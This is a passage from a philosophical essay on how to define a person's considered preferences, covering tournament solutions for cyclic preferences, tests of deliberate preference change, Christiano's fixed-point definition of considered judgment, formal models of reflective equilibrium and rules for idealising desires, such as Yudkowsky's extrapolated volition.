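Suppose one option beats another when most arguments favour it, and three arguments rank four options as follows: $a, b, c, d$; then $b, c, d, a$; then $d, a, b, c$. The comparisons come out like this:

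| Option | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b$, $c$ | $d$ |
| $b$ | $c$, $d$ | $a$ |
| $c$ | $d$ | $a$, $b$ |
| $d$ | $a$ | $b$, $c$ |

In a cycle, every option loses to another, so none is maximal. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, surveys rules for choosing in such cases. Most of the rules come from voting theory, where voters play the role that arguments play here. The rules apply when exactly one option in each pair beats the other.

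The *top cycle* is the smallest group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group. An option belongs to it exactly when a chain of victories leads from that option to each of the others. Here the top cycle contains all four options. Option $c$ beats only $d$, but it belongs because $d$ beats $a$ and $a$ beats $b$.

The *uncovered set* is smaller. One option covers another if it beats that option and also beats everything that the other option beats. Here $b$ covers $c$, because $b$ beats both $c$ and $d$, the only option that $c$ beats. Nothing covers $a$, $b$ or $d$, so these three form the uncovered set. An option belongs to this set exactly when it can reach every other option in at most two steps. For example, $b$ loses to $a$ but reaches it in two steps, because $b$ beats $d$ and $d$ beats $a$. Option $c$ is excluded because it needs three steps to reach $b$.

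Under both rules, an option can offset a direct defeat by beating the winner indirectly. This makes sense if we think that "better than" is really transitive and that some of the comparisons are mistaken. Suppose $a$ beats $b$, but $b$ beats $d$ and $d$ beats $a$. The last two results are then some evidence that $b$ is better than $a$, which we can weigh against the direct comparison. The top cycle allows a chain of any length, while the uncovered set allows only one intermediate option. The uncovered set's stricter limit seems better here, since a longer chain has more chances for a mistake. Both rules also require the chain to start with the option itself, whereas Dung's notion of defence would readmit an option just because something else beats its rival.

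The top cycle is so lenient that it keeps $c$ in this case, even though all three arguments rank $b$ above $c$. The uncovered set never keeps an option if every argument ranks the same other option above it. Brandt and colleagues report that it is the most inclusive rule with this property among those that use only the pairwise results.

Another approach is to correct the cycle. Slater's rule reverses as few comparisons as possible to get a consistent ranking, then picks the option at the top. Reversing only the victory of $d$ over $a$ gives the ranking $a, b, c, d$, so the rule picks $a$. This gives a single answer, but it relies on the reversed comparison being the mistaken one.

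These rules specify which options to keep, but not how someone with cyclic preferences could settle on one of them. In *Cognitive Equilibrium*, Vartiainen (2006) models a single person who has one option "on the table" and at each step either chooses it or replaces it. She can settle only on a maximal option if her next step depends only on the current option, but she can always find a way to settle if it can also depend on what she considered earlier.

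For example, suppose $x$ is the current option, and $y$ beats $x$, $x$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $y$. She would rather have $y$ than $x$. But suppose she also knows that if she gives up $x$ for $y$, she will then give up $y$ for $z$. Giving up $x$ would leave her with $z$, which is worse than $x$, so she stops at $x$.

Vartiainen shows that the largest set of options at which such a person can stop is found by applying the uncovered set repeatedly until no more options drop out. In the four-option case, she could stop at $a$, $b$ or $d$, but not at $c$. This gives the uncovered set some support from the way a single person might reason. It is less clear that she endorses the option at which she stops, since she still prefers another option to it and holds back only because she foresees where she would move next.

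Bradley (2015) takes a stricter view in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. He argues that rational preferences may be incomplete and need not be transitive, but must satisfy Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle that contains a strict preference. He shows that the rule of choice he favours always leaves at least one option exactly when preferences meet this condition. On his view, someone with the preferences in the table should revise them before choosing, and a rule for choosing from a cycle only hides the problem.

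### Testing whether a change of mind was deliberate

In *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020) offer a test that an observer can use to tell whether Ana changed her mind for a reason. The test uses only her preferences at different times and a list of each option's attributes. They assume that at any time she treats some attributes as relevant and ignores the rest.

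The test has two parts. The *principle of sufficient reason* allows her preferences to change only because she has started or stopped treating some attribute as relevant. If the attributes she now treats as relevant in two options match those she treated as relevant in two others last year, she must rank the two pairs in the same way. The *principle of deliberation* forbids her from changing her mind twice about the same attributes unless her view of some other attribute has also changed.

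One of their examples involves an employer who compares candidates on education, experience and gender. Suppose she has been judging by gender alone and now switches to experience alone. She must have been able to reconsider both attributes, so she could also have kept gender alone, used both or used neither. Because she passed over those options, she can't adopt any of them later while education remains irrelevant to her. She can later take up education and drop experience, since education was not part of her earlier change.

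Boissonnet and colleagues prove that a person's preferences satisfy both principles exactly when we can describe her as maximising in two ways. At each time, she picks the best option according to a fixed ordering of combinations of attributes. Between times, she picks the best set of relevant attributes according to a *meta-preference*, which ranks those sets. She can add or drop only attributes she is currently aware of, so she may not reach the set she would like best. Each change reveals part of the meta-preference. The employer's change shows that she ranks using experience alone above using gender alone, both or neither.

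Ana's endless switching between staying and retraining would fail this test. If she goes by pay alone, then by meaning alone, then by pay alone again, and nothing else has changed, no meta-preference can explain the switching. But if she has also started to care about free time, she can return to pay without failing the test.

The paper interprets the two kinds of failure differently. If a change breaks the principle of sufficient reason, the observer has probably missed something, such as an attribute that is not on the list or a new discovery about the consequences of one that is. If a change breaks the principle of deliberation, it may come from a nudge, conformity or chance. The observer has to set the list of attributes before seeing the choices, because otherwise a new attribute could explain almost any reversal.

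Passing the test shows that someone's changes of mind are consistent, but not that she would stand by them. The meta-preference behind them may be self-serving. In one version of the model, people treat attributes as relevant only when doing so makes their best option look better. For example, a voter who likes a candidate's strong convictions ignores news of corruption because it would spoil her view of the candidate. Her changes of mind satisfy both principles, but a good argument might easily lead her to give up this way of thinking.

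### Several considered preferences or none

A process is path dependent if its end point depends on the order in which things come up. An early version of the paper by Boissonnet and colleagues gives a simple example in which two voters agree about everything. When they consider both ideology and corruption, they prefer a corrupt right-wing candidate to an honest left-wing one. But they think it is best to judge candidates by corruption alone, then by both attributes, then by ideology alone, and worst to judge them by neither.

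One voter learns about the candidates' ideology first and takes it into account. When she later learns about the corruption, she can reconsider only that attribute, so she takes both into account and supports the right-wing candidate. The other voter learns about the corruption first. When ideology comes up, he leaves it out and supports the left-wing candidate.

This doesn't show that the voters have two considered preferences, or none, because the first voter hasn't finished deliberating. Both voters agree that corruption alone is the best basis for judging candidates, and she would adopt it if she could reconsider both attributes together. When path dependence comes from considering things one at a time, reconsidering them together may remove it.

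Ana's case is harder because the order of the arguments determined whether she stayed or retrained, even though she heard both in full in the two constructive discussions that started from part-time. On Cailloux's definition, she has no deliberated preference between the two options, because neither argument convinces her in both orders. If a definition instead returns a set of options, the set can contain both, and the order only determines which one she reaches. Chung and Duggan's theorem fits this second description well, since the end points are the options returned by the single-argument definition, which does not involve order.

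*Rational choice* contains a test that helps to decide between these descriptions. A person's choices are rational by this test if no series of decisions could lead her to an outcome she would not have chosen directly from all those available at the start. Suppose someone would choose salad from the combined menus of two restaurants, but picks the restaurant that does not serve it. We could argue her out of this by pointing out that her choice keeps her from what she wants.

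Cyclic preferences can pass this test, contrary to Bradley's view. In one of the paper's examples, someone accepts one unit of pain for two dollars, and a second unit for two dollars more, but prefers no pain and no money to two units of pain and four dollars. If she would accept any of the three outcomes when choosing from all of them, no series of choices among them can leave her with something she would have refused at the start. She may always prefer some other outcome to the one she gets, but we can't show her from her own choices that she has gone wrong.

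The test concerns series of decisions, but we can apply the same idea to series of arguments. If Ana would accept either staying or retraining when she has both arguments and all four options in view, then path dependence between those two is harmless, and is evidence that she has several considered preferences. If some order of the arguments leads her to the sabbatical, which she would not accept from the full list, there is a fault in how she deliberated.

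This still assumes that she has a settled view of which options she would accept. Suppose she heard the argument from meaning first and decided to stay. An analyst can't try the other order on her, but he can tell her that it would probably have led her to retraining. She might reply that retraining would have been fine too, and then both options belong in her considered set. She might decide that one of the arguments had influenced her only because it came last, and settle on the option the other one supports. Or she might switch to retraining, remember the argument from pay, and switch back. Then she has no considered preference between the two yet, and a set containing both would wrongly imply that she could choose either one and stand by it.

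## Considered judgment as a fixed point of reflection

Ana keeps switching between staying and retraining. A settled answer would be one she would give again after thinking further. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. For example, 0 and 1 are fixed points of squaring. If we treat reflection as a function that takes a body of judgments and returns a revised one, a person's considered judgment could be a fixed point of reflection.

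The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano develops this idea in *Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay on the website Arbital. He starts by noting that the answer to one question usually depends on the answers to others. For example, how long a flight takes depends on the weather, the crew and the congestion at the destination, and how good the crew is depends on each of its members. Knowing the right answers to all the related questions first would help us answer the original one.

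With Ana in Christiano's place, the definition runs as follows. Let $J$ be a function that answers any question. Ana receives a question $Q$ and has a few days to answer it. She can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends, and she can also put any question to $J$, which answers at once. Write $R[J](Q)$ for the answer she gives at the end. $R[J]$ is then another function that answers any question, and it should be at least as good as $J$, since Ana could always just copy $J$'s answer. $J$ is her considered judgment if

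$$J = R[J].$$

In that case, whatever Ana asks $J$, she gets the answer she would have given after spending the same few days on that question. Christiano holds Ana and her surroundings constant each time, so only $Q$ and $J$ vary.

### Existence and uniqueness

This definition is circular, so there may be no $J$ that satisfies it. Suppose Ana distrusts $J$ so much that she always gives the opposite answer to a yes-or-no question. Then neither yes nor no is stable. Christiano avoids this problem by allowing $J$ to be random. If $J$ outputs yes with probability $p$, Ana says yes with probability $1-p$, so $J$ is stable only when $p = 1/2$.

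He then appeals to Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which states that a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex region to itself has at least one fixed point. For a single yes-or-no question, a graph of Ana's probability of saying yes against $J$'s shows why. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, where $J$ never says yes, and ends on or below it at the right edge, where $J$ always does. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal.

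For the general case, Christiano limits questions and answers to files of at most one gigabyte. The number of possible files is finite, so $J$ is a finite list of probabilities, and the set of all such lists is the kind of region Brouwer's theorem requires. Ana can consult $J$ only a limited number of times in a few days, so a small change in $J$'s probabilities makes only a small change in hers. The theorem therefore applies regardless of how well Ana reasons.

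There can be more than one fixed point. Suppose Ana faces the questions "Would nursing suit me?" and "Is the argument from meaning a good one?", and answers each by copying $J$'s answer to the other. Then any $J$ that assigns the same probability of "yes" to both questions is stable, including a certain yes to both and a certain no to both, and nothing about nursing or Ana's life helps to decide between them.

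A little independent judgment can fix this. Suppose the right answer to both questions is yes, and Ana has a 10% chance of working out each answer for herself before she resorts to copying. The only fixed point is then a $J$ that always says yes. But independent judgment is not always enough. Suppose there is one question, and whenever Ana fails to work out the answer, she takes the precaution of asking $J$ three times and going with the majority. If $J$'s three answers are independent, the condition for a fixed point is

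$$p = 0.1 + 0.9\,(3p^2 - 2p^3),$$

which has the solutions 1, 1/3 and 1/6. At 1/6, $J$ is wrong five times out of six. Most majorities are then wrong too, and they almost cancel out the occasions on which Ana sees the answer herself. If she had asked $J$ only once, the sole fixed point would have been the correct one.

Christiano discusses the problem in the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a later version of the idea. HCH is a person who can consult a copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on. A commenter suggested that one fixed point might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that there is a whole class of solutions unless the questions are well-founded, meaning that every chain of questions ends at one the person answers without help. He added that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to do the work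 of excluding it.

Well-founded questions have a unique solution because each answer depends only on the answers to earlier questions, starting with those Ana can answer without $J$. To decide whether White wins from a position in chess, Ana asks $J$ about every position that White could reach in one move. She recognises checkmate herself, so if $J$ is right about the later positions, she is right about this one. But chess positions can repeat, so a question can depend on itself, and then a fixed point can give it any answer. Ana can prevent this by stating in each question how many moves remain before the game counts as a draw.

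### Whether the answers would be good

Christiano is optimistic about his own considered judgment because breaking questions into smaller ones is so powerful. To find the best proposal of some kind, Ana can divide the possible proposals into two groups, ask $J$ for the best in each, and compare the two, so she only has to be able to tell which of two proposals is better. She can search for flaws in an argument in the same exhaustive way, or ask $J$ how to approach a question in the first place. Before reading an answer, she can ask $J$ whether reading it would lead her into a mistake.

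Ana can make searching much easier by making her own best guess, asking $J$ the same question, and keeping whichever answer is better. Suppose she finds the best answer on her own with probability $\varepsilon > 0$, and $J$ gives it with probability $q$. She then ends up with the best answer with probability $q + (1-q)\varepsilon$. At a fixed point this must equal $q$, so $q = 1$ however small $\varepsilon$ is, and $J$ always gives the best answer. Christiano calls this approach dangerous. The "best" answer in this calculation is whichever one Ana would rate highest on seeing it, so if that answer is extremely persuasive but wrong, $J$ will always give it.

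The extreme case is an answer $V$ that makes anyone who reads it answer $V$ to whatever they were asked. A $J$ that always returns $V$ is then a fixed point. Christiano thinks this is unlikely, since people can answer some questions directly and such a $V$ may not exist. He is more concerned about milder cases, in which errors spread through a network of related questions. He compares the problem to computing on unreliable hardware, where checking helps only if the checks remove more errors than they introduce. He expects careful people to meet this condition, but says that if they cannot, it would be better to stick to well-founded questions.

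Christiano's other main worry is that the person may not be clever enough to use the process. A four-year-old with access to her own considered judgment about political economy would probably do no better than her first thought, and a wiser version of us might think the same about our considered judgment. Christiano replies that adults may have crossed a threshold, because they know to ask how they should approach a question and have time to use the answer. This reply is most convincing for chess, where he expects an adult's considered judgment to be perfect and a four-year-old's to be terrible, and less convincing for Ana's career, because nothing like checkmate settles whether meaning matters more than pay.

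It is hard to judge what HCH could do. The commenter who raised the "universal answer" also asked about a limited version with ten levels, in which each copy thinks for one day and puts ten questions to the level below. That adds up to about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this might take someone from knowing no calculus to general relativity, but admitted that most people were less optimistic. However many copies there are, each has only one day to learn, and the commenter replied that this is not long enough even to become fluent in calculus.

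Unlike Railton's idealised adviser, $J$ does not know facts that Ana cannot find out. Christiano does not think this matters much for practical questions. If the right decision depends on an unknown fact, $J$ can recommend an experiment.

### Approximating J with a predictor

Christiano wanted the definition for a machine that would query $J$ about what to do and then do it. He assumes an algorithm that is very good at predicting the next item in a sequence. The program keeps a log of questions, each followed by Ana's answer. To compute $J(Q)$, it adds $Q$ to the end of the log and predicts what comes next. In 1% of cases, it also generates a random question, Ana spends a few days answering it with $J$'s help, and the program adds the question and her answer to the log. If the predictions are perfect, $J(Q)$ is always what Ana would say after consulting $J$, so $J = R[J]$.

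Slightly imperfect predictions are a problem because nearly all random files are gibberish. A predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question anyone would want to ask. Ana might also behave strangely if a supposedly random file contained a sensible question about scientific method.

The solution is to train the predictor on the kinds of question that $J$ actually receives. The program now uses the predictor to guess such a question, and Ana answers it with $J$'s help. Half the time, the program records this question with her answer. Otherwise, it records only a question, picked at random from those that $J$ had to answer during the round. A marker in the log distinguishes the two kinds of entry. The predictor therefore learns both what Ana would answer and what people ask $J$. If it learns to predict people's questions well, the questions it is trained on resemble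 the real ones.

Better training questions do not solve the problem of multiple fixed points. When Ana copies $J$'s answers, a prediction that she will say yes to both questions comes true, and so does a prediction that she will say no to both. Both predictors are perfectly accurate, and the program ends up with one or the other depending on what is already in the log.

### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

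Christiano's definition does not describe how a person would reach a fixed point. If Ana always contradicts $J$, and we repeatedly replace $J$ with her answers, the answers alternate between yes and no forever. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) models a process that is certain to stop. It follows the informal idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her judgments and principles to each other.

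The model represents a topic by a fixed list of $N$ sentences, their negations, and the inferences between them. The person's commitments are the sentences she currently accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list. Three scores, each with a maximum of 1, measure how good the pair of commitments and theory is.

| Score | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Account | how well the theory's consequences match her commitments | $1-(d/N)^2$, where $d$ adds 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence on which she has no commitment |
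| Systematicity | how much the theory implies from how few principles | $1-((k-1)/m)^2$ for $k$ principles with $m$ consequences, including the principles themselves |
| Faithfulness | how far she keeps her initial commitments | $1-(l/N)^2$, where $l$ is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed |

The total is a weighted average of the three. The person first holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest total. Then she holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest total. She repeats these steps until neither changes anything. If several choices tie, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. Every change therefore raises the total, so she can never return to a state she has left. Since there are only finitely many states, she eventually stops.

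In one of the paper's examples there are seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Someone starts out accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is inconsistent because 2 rules out 4. She adopts sentence 1 as her theory, because this one principle implies three of her four commitments. It also implies that 2 is false. If she accepts the theory's other consequences, the formulas give these totals:

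| Her view of sentence 2 | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts it | 0.980 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| has no view | 0.998 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.997 |
| rejects it | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.998 |

She therefore rejects a sentence she began by accepting, and the inconsistency disappears. With more weight on faithfulness she would have kept it.

Someone who starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7 can reach either of two outcomes. Sentences 1 and 2 each account for part of what she believes, and by symmetry they do equally well. A random choice determines whether she ends up accepting 4 and rejecting 6 or the reverse, although she accepted both at the start.

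### What the simulations found

The process can stop too early because it changes only the theory or only the commitments at each step, so it may miss an improvement that requires changing both. Beisbart and colleagues ran it 500 times with random initial commitments, and it reached the highest possible total in 95% of runs. In 75% of those cases, the person was also in full reflective equilibrium, where the theory implies all her commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

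Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium merely reshuffles a person's initial prejudices. In the model, this is true if faithfulness has all the weight, since the person then never changes a commitment, and it becomes less true as the other weights increase. There is no agreed method for setting the weights. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants, and found that the results depend heavily on the weights and the number of sentences. They declined to draw any general conclusion about which model works best.

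Critics have also objected that people who follow the method may never agree. Andreas Freivogel tested this with the same model, in a study that Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) summarise in *Reflective equilibrium: conception, formalization, application*. He randomly generated 26,000 starting points, each with seven sentences. The process could reach at least one full equilibrium from 13,621 of them, and only one from 77% of those. Among 2,444 pairs of different starting points with the same inferences and a single full equilibrium each, only 27% led to the same equilibrium.

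The process made people's views more compatible, raising the share of pairs whose commitments could be combined without contradiction from 7% to 31%. Many of the random starting points contradicted themselves and were therefore incompatible with anything, so part of this increase does not reflect people moving towards each other.

Freivogel also tried every possible set of initial commitments for 30 patterns of inference. Each pattern had 2,186 sets, which typically led to only about 22 different full equilibria, so the method rules out most positions. Yet for every sentence in every pattern, some equilibrium included the sentence and another included its negation. The model's answer to any single question therefore depends on the person's initial commitments. Freivogel concludes that several positions may be equally justified.

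In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model, in which people consider cases one at a time, and found even less agreement. A case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition about a case conflicts with the principle, the person can change the central case, change the limit, suppress the intuition or come back to the case later. Ten people with different initial principles usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Even people who started with the same principle often diverged, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict gave them another choice to make.

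This model probably exaggerates the divergence, because people can never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule to ensure that each person reaches an equilibrium, but it also makes early differences permanent. In their later work, which Brun and colleagues also describe, people can see how others have classified a case, and groups that communicate more are more likely to agree.

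### Stability and survival against arguments

In the copying example, Ana's belief that nursing would suit her can be perfectly stable although she has no argument for it. On Cailloux and Meinard's definition, a claim without any supporting argument is untenable. Their definition always gives exactly one set of justifiable claims, though that set may be empty. Christiano's definition guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be many.

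The two definitions also treat moods differently. A decisive argument must withstand objections from every perspective open to Ana. Christiano's definition starts her from the same state of mind every time, so if she begins on a day when she thinks she tires of every new enthusiasm, that opinion may influence all of $J$'s answers. Starting her on a better day would give a different function $R$, and possibly different fixed points.

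Dung's grounded extension suggests how to handle several fixed points. When the arguments from pay and meaning attack each other, each alone is a fixed point of his function $F$, but the grounded extension, which is the smallest fixed point, is empty, so it accepts neither argument. We could similarly adopt a cautious rule that keeps only the answers on which all of Ana's fixed points agree. A permissive rule would instead include in her considered set every option that at least one fixed point recommends. The permissive rule suits a deadlock between two good arguments, but it would also admit any option that a self-reproducing bad answer recommends. Such answers are a problem for the cautious rule too, because a single bad fixed point can remove an answer on which all the others agree.

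Ana can partly test whether a proposed $J$ is her considered judgment. She picks a question, spends a few days on it with $J$'s help, and compares her answer with $J$'s. (If $J$'s answers are random, she has to repeat this from the same starting point and compare frequencies.) A mismatch shows that $J$ is not a fixed point. But every fixed point passes, including the one that returns $V$ for every question, so the test can't distinguish good fixed points from bad ones. An analyst who brings her a counterargument may do better, because he can raise something that would not have come up between her and $J$. Christiano lets her consult friends during those few days, but she has to think of asking them.

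## Which information, arguments and conditions are ruled out

Both friends and people with something to sell can bring Ana objections she would never have thought of. Suppose a travel agent tells her a true story about a man who put off seeing the world until he retired and then died a week later, and it moves her so much that she ranks the sabbatical first. If the story counts as an argument alongside those from pay and meaning, the sabbatical enters her single-argument set and her pairwise set grows to include all four options, so the pairwise set no longer helps her choose.

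Another argument could leave the set empty. Suppose a persuasive speaker tells Ana that people choose jobs on impulse and invent their reasons afterwards, so no argument about careers deserves any weight. She finds this silly by day but convincing late at night. On Cailloux and Meinard's definition, the arguments from pay and meaning are then not decisive, because the speaker's argument trumps them from at least one perspective. The speaker's argument doesn't support any option itself, so none of her twelve claims is justifiable.

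The definitions take as given both the arguments and the states of mind in which the person judges them. Somebody has to decide which ones to include, as Bernheim and Rangel do when they discard suspect choices. The decision is hard because the travel agent told Ana no lies, and a grieving friend might have told her the same story for her own good.

### Rules that philosophers have proposed

Brandt restricts how information may reach a person. In the procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, as Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person confronts her desire for something for its own sake with the relevant information, "repeatedly representing it" in an "ideally vivid" way and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if and only if it could survive this. The procedure excludes "prestige of someone, use of evaluative language, extrinsic reward or punishment"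 and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Brandt thought any of these could bring somebody's values into the process, and he wanted only facts and logic to influence it.

Brandt's ban on evaluative language excludes many arguments. Ana may consider the prediction "You would feel more fulfilled as a nurse", but not the evaluation "Nursing is more worthwhile than your present job". If her argument from meaning is just that evaluation, the rule leaves her with only the argument from pay. But the travel agent's story contains no evaluative words and is extremely vivid, so the rule allows it if it is relevant.

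Sennett objects that a desire can survive the procedure simply because facts don't affect it. An alcoholic may know that he lost his family and his job because of drinking, and still want to drink. His desire is rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt accepted such results for desires that people learn very early and cannot get rid of. Sennett instead suggests three classes: irrational desires, which the facts would alter; rational desires, which the facts would create or strengthen; and non-rational desires, which the facts would not affect. Cailloux and Meinard's definition avoids the problem by requiring a decisive argument in favour of a claim, so a person's stubbornness does not count as support for it.

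Harsanyi defined what a person rationally wants as what he would prefer if he had all the relevant facts, "always reasoned with the greatest possible care" and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice" (quoted by crazy88 and a co-author on the forum LessWrong). This corrects misinformed preferences. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, because of their content. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering" preferences. Harsanyi wanted to know which preferences should count when a society adds up everyone's interests, and there are good moral reasons to ignore malice in that sum. But a malicious person might stand by his malice after hearing every argument against it, so a set without it would not describe what he endorses.

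Other philosophers require less than full information. As Sobel points out, Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that she be able to imagine the options accurately. Smith requires that she be beyond any rational criticism, but this condition excludes nothing in particular until someone specifies what is open to rational criticism.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, was looking for a goal to give a very powerful AI. His proposal covers all of humanity, but it starts from what one person wants. Fred would like a diamond, and he asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, since that is the box he would choose if he knew. Most cases require more than one missing fact. Yudkowsky,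 in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person:

- She knows more about the facts and about what would happen.
- She can consider more arguments and assess whether they are valid.
- She understands herself better and, to some degree, has more self-control.

The validity condition matters because someone who just considered more arguments, valid or not, would eventually encounter one that took over her mind. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay also allows the process to ignore some social influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television show.

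Yudkowsky's rule can also remove desires. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and has made up the explanation. He also thinks hatred never justifies killing, and if his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition because Fred would disown it. Harsanyi would also leave it out, but because it is malicious. If Fred would still endorse his hatred after any amount of reflection, only Harsanyi's rule would remove the desire.

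### Standards from outside the person

Anyone who proposes a rule has to justify it. One way is to appeal to a standard that does not depend on what the person thinks of it, and accuracy is the most promising candidate. It excludes lies and weakens the travel agent's story, because Ana can look up how many people die soon after they retire. But if she has seen the figures and the story still makes her want to travel, she is no longer mistaken about anything, so accuracy gives us no reason to discount her new preference.

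We could instead exclude any method of persuasion that would have worked just as well for the opposite conclusion. This test would exclude the travel agent's story, because a story about someone who came home to find that he had no job could have put Ana off travelling. But many of the things people care about most have equally accidental origins. If Ana loves the cello because there was one in the house when she was small, the test would exclude that love too, since she would have come to love the piano if there had been one instead.

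Other standards assume something about what matters. Harsanyi wants the state of mind that is best for rational choice, which many people would take to be calm. Calm helps when choosing a pension, but Ana might learn something about nursing from being deeply moved on a hospital ward. Yudkowsky concedes that even "know more" seems value-laden. The economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden similarly describe "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" as "inescapably normative".

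Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) turns this into an objection to any view on which a person's desires make things good for her. In Sobel's summary, Enoch compares idealising desires to putting a new battery in a watch. A new battery makes sense because we want the watch to show the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and there would be no reason to improve the watch. So someone who improves a person's desires before consulting them seems to believe that what is good for her does not depend on her desires, which the view denies.

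Enoch considers several replies to his argument. Idealised desires give more plausible answers than actual ones, but he thinks it is ad hoc to add a condition to a theory only to get those answers. People also try to imagine an option fully before deciding whether it would be good for them, but Enoch says they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to find. He concedes that his argument does not defeat proposals to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that many defenders of idealisation, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, present their accounts as revisions of this kind.

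Sobel's own reply is that there is an independent fact to get right, which is what the option would be like. He describes a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleans the person's palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry each time, and varies the order. The tester needs no view about which flavour she ought to like, because the aim is only that she taste each one properly. Similarly, someone who wants a life she has badly misunderstood wants, in a sense, only the life she imagines. Her desire is more truly for the real life if she would still want it once she pictured it accurately. The philosopher Donald Hubin responds differently. He counts only what people actually want for its own sake and uses information only to find the means. This is enough for someone about to drink petrol, believing it is gin, but not for Ana, who wants both money and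 meaning and has to weigh them.

Enoch rejected Sobel's defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The defence does seem to justify giving Ana a realistic idea of a night shift or of life on a lower salary, but it helps much less with arguments. "You care too much about money for someone with no children" does not describe any of her options, so we cannot decide whether to let it in by asking whether it gives her an accurate picture of them. The ice cream tester also varies the order of the flavours because he assumes that any effect of order is an error. That is reasonable for ice cream, but we would need a further argument to show that whatever Ana felt after hearing about meaning last was an error.

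### The person's own endorsement

The alternative is to let Ana choose the rule. Yudkowsky's volition is "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so it counts only the desires and traits that the person would want it to count. If Ana would rather not be someone whom a sad story can send round the world, her own standard excludes the story, so the exclusion isn't imposed on her.

But she may not have a single standard. Perhaps she distrusts sudden enthusiasms and also thinks she has been too cautious all her life. She would then have a conflict about how to deliberate, as well as her original conflict between pay and meaning.

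It is also unclear why a person's opinion about a desire should outrank the desire. A woman's wish that she didn't envy her sister is a separate attitude from the envy. As Sobel notes, Smith argued that philosophers who base reasons on desires have no grounds for preferring desires about desires to whichever desire is stronger. Yudkowsky acknowledges the difficulty, saying that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

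Finally, Ana may be wrong about the rule. Suppose she decides to listen only to people who have known her since childhood. This would exclude the travel agent, but also every nurse she has ever met. To say that she would choose a better rule if she thought about it properly, we need another rule for what counts as thinking properly. Requiring her to approve that rule on further reflection leads to an infinite regress, while using her original rule to justify itself is circular.

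### Whether a fixed point ends the regress

A circle is less worrying if we are looking for a fixed point, since Christiano's definition of considered judgment was circular in the same way. Let $E(r)$ be the rule that Ana would endorse after deliberating under rule $r$. We could then require the rule to satisfy

$$r = E(r).$$

Suppose she has three rules to choose from, and her reactions are as follows.

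| Rule | Which arguments count | Rule she endorses after using it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | all of them | Overnight |
| Overnight | those that still convince her the next morning | Overnight |
| Closed | those that the travel agent approves | Closed |

Under the open rule, the agent gets carried away by her story. She regrets it the next day and decides to wait overnight before deciding things in future. When she considers this overnight rule under the rule itself, she finds no reason to change it. The rule is therefore a fixed point, and the regress stops because she needs no further rule to justify it.

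But the closed rule is also a fixed point. If Ana hears only what the agent approves, she hears that his critics are envious and that he understands her better than anyone, and she keeps endorsing the rule. A rule can therefore pass the test because it is good or because it keeps out objections to itself. There might also be no fixed point. Ana might try the overnight rule, find it too cautious, return to the open rule, and keep alternating between them. Christiano guaranteed a fixed point by letting answers be random, but it would be odd to call a rule a person's own standard if it admitted arguments at random.

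One remedy is to start from the rule Ana uses now and make only changes she approves at each step. Starting from the open rule, she arrives at the overnight rule and never considers the closed one. This is better than accepting just any fixed point. It also fits one of Yudkowsky's measures, "distance", which depends partly on how firm the steps are from the present person to the extrapolated one.

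The remedy fails if the first manipulative argument is persuasive enough. The agent might add to his story that people who sleep on decisions never do anything, and that Ana should let him judge which objections are worth her time. If this convinces her at once, the open rule leads to the closed rule, and she approves the step. To prevent this, she would have had to exclude the argument before she had a rule that excluded it. A fixed point therefore ends the regress only if her initial standards can resist the worst arguments she will meet, and she cannot use the equation to check whether they can.

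### Many ways to present the same facts

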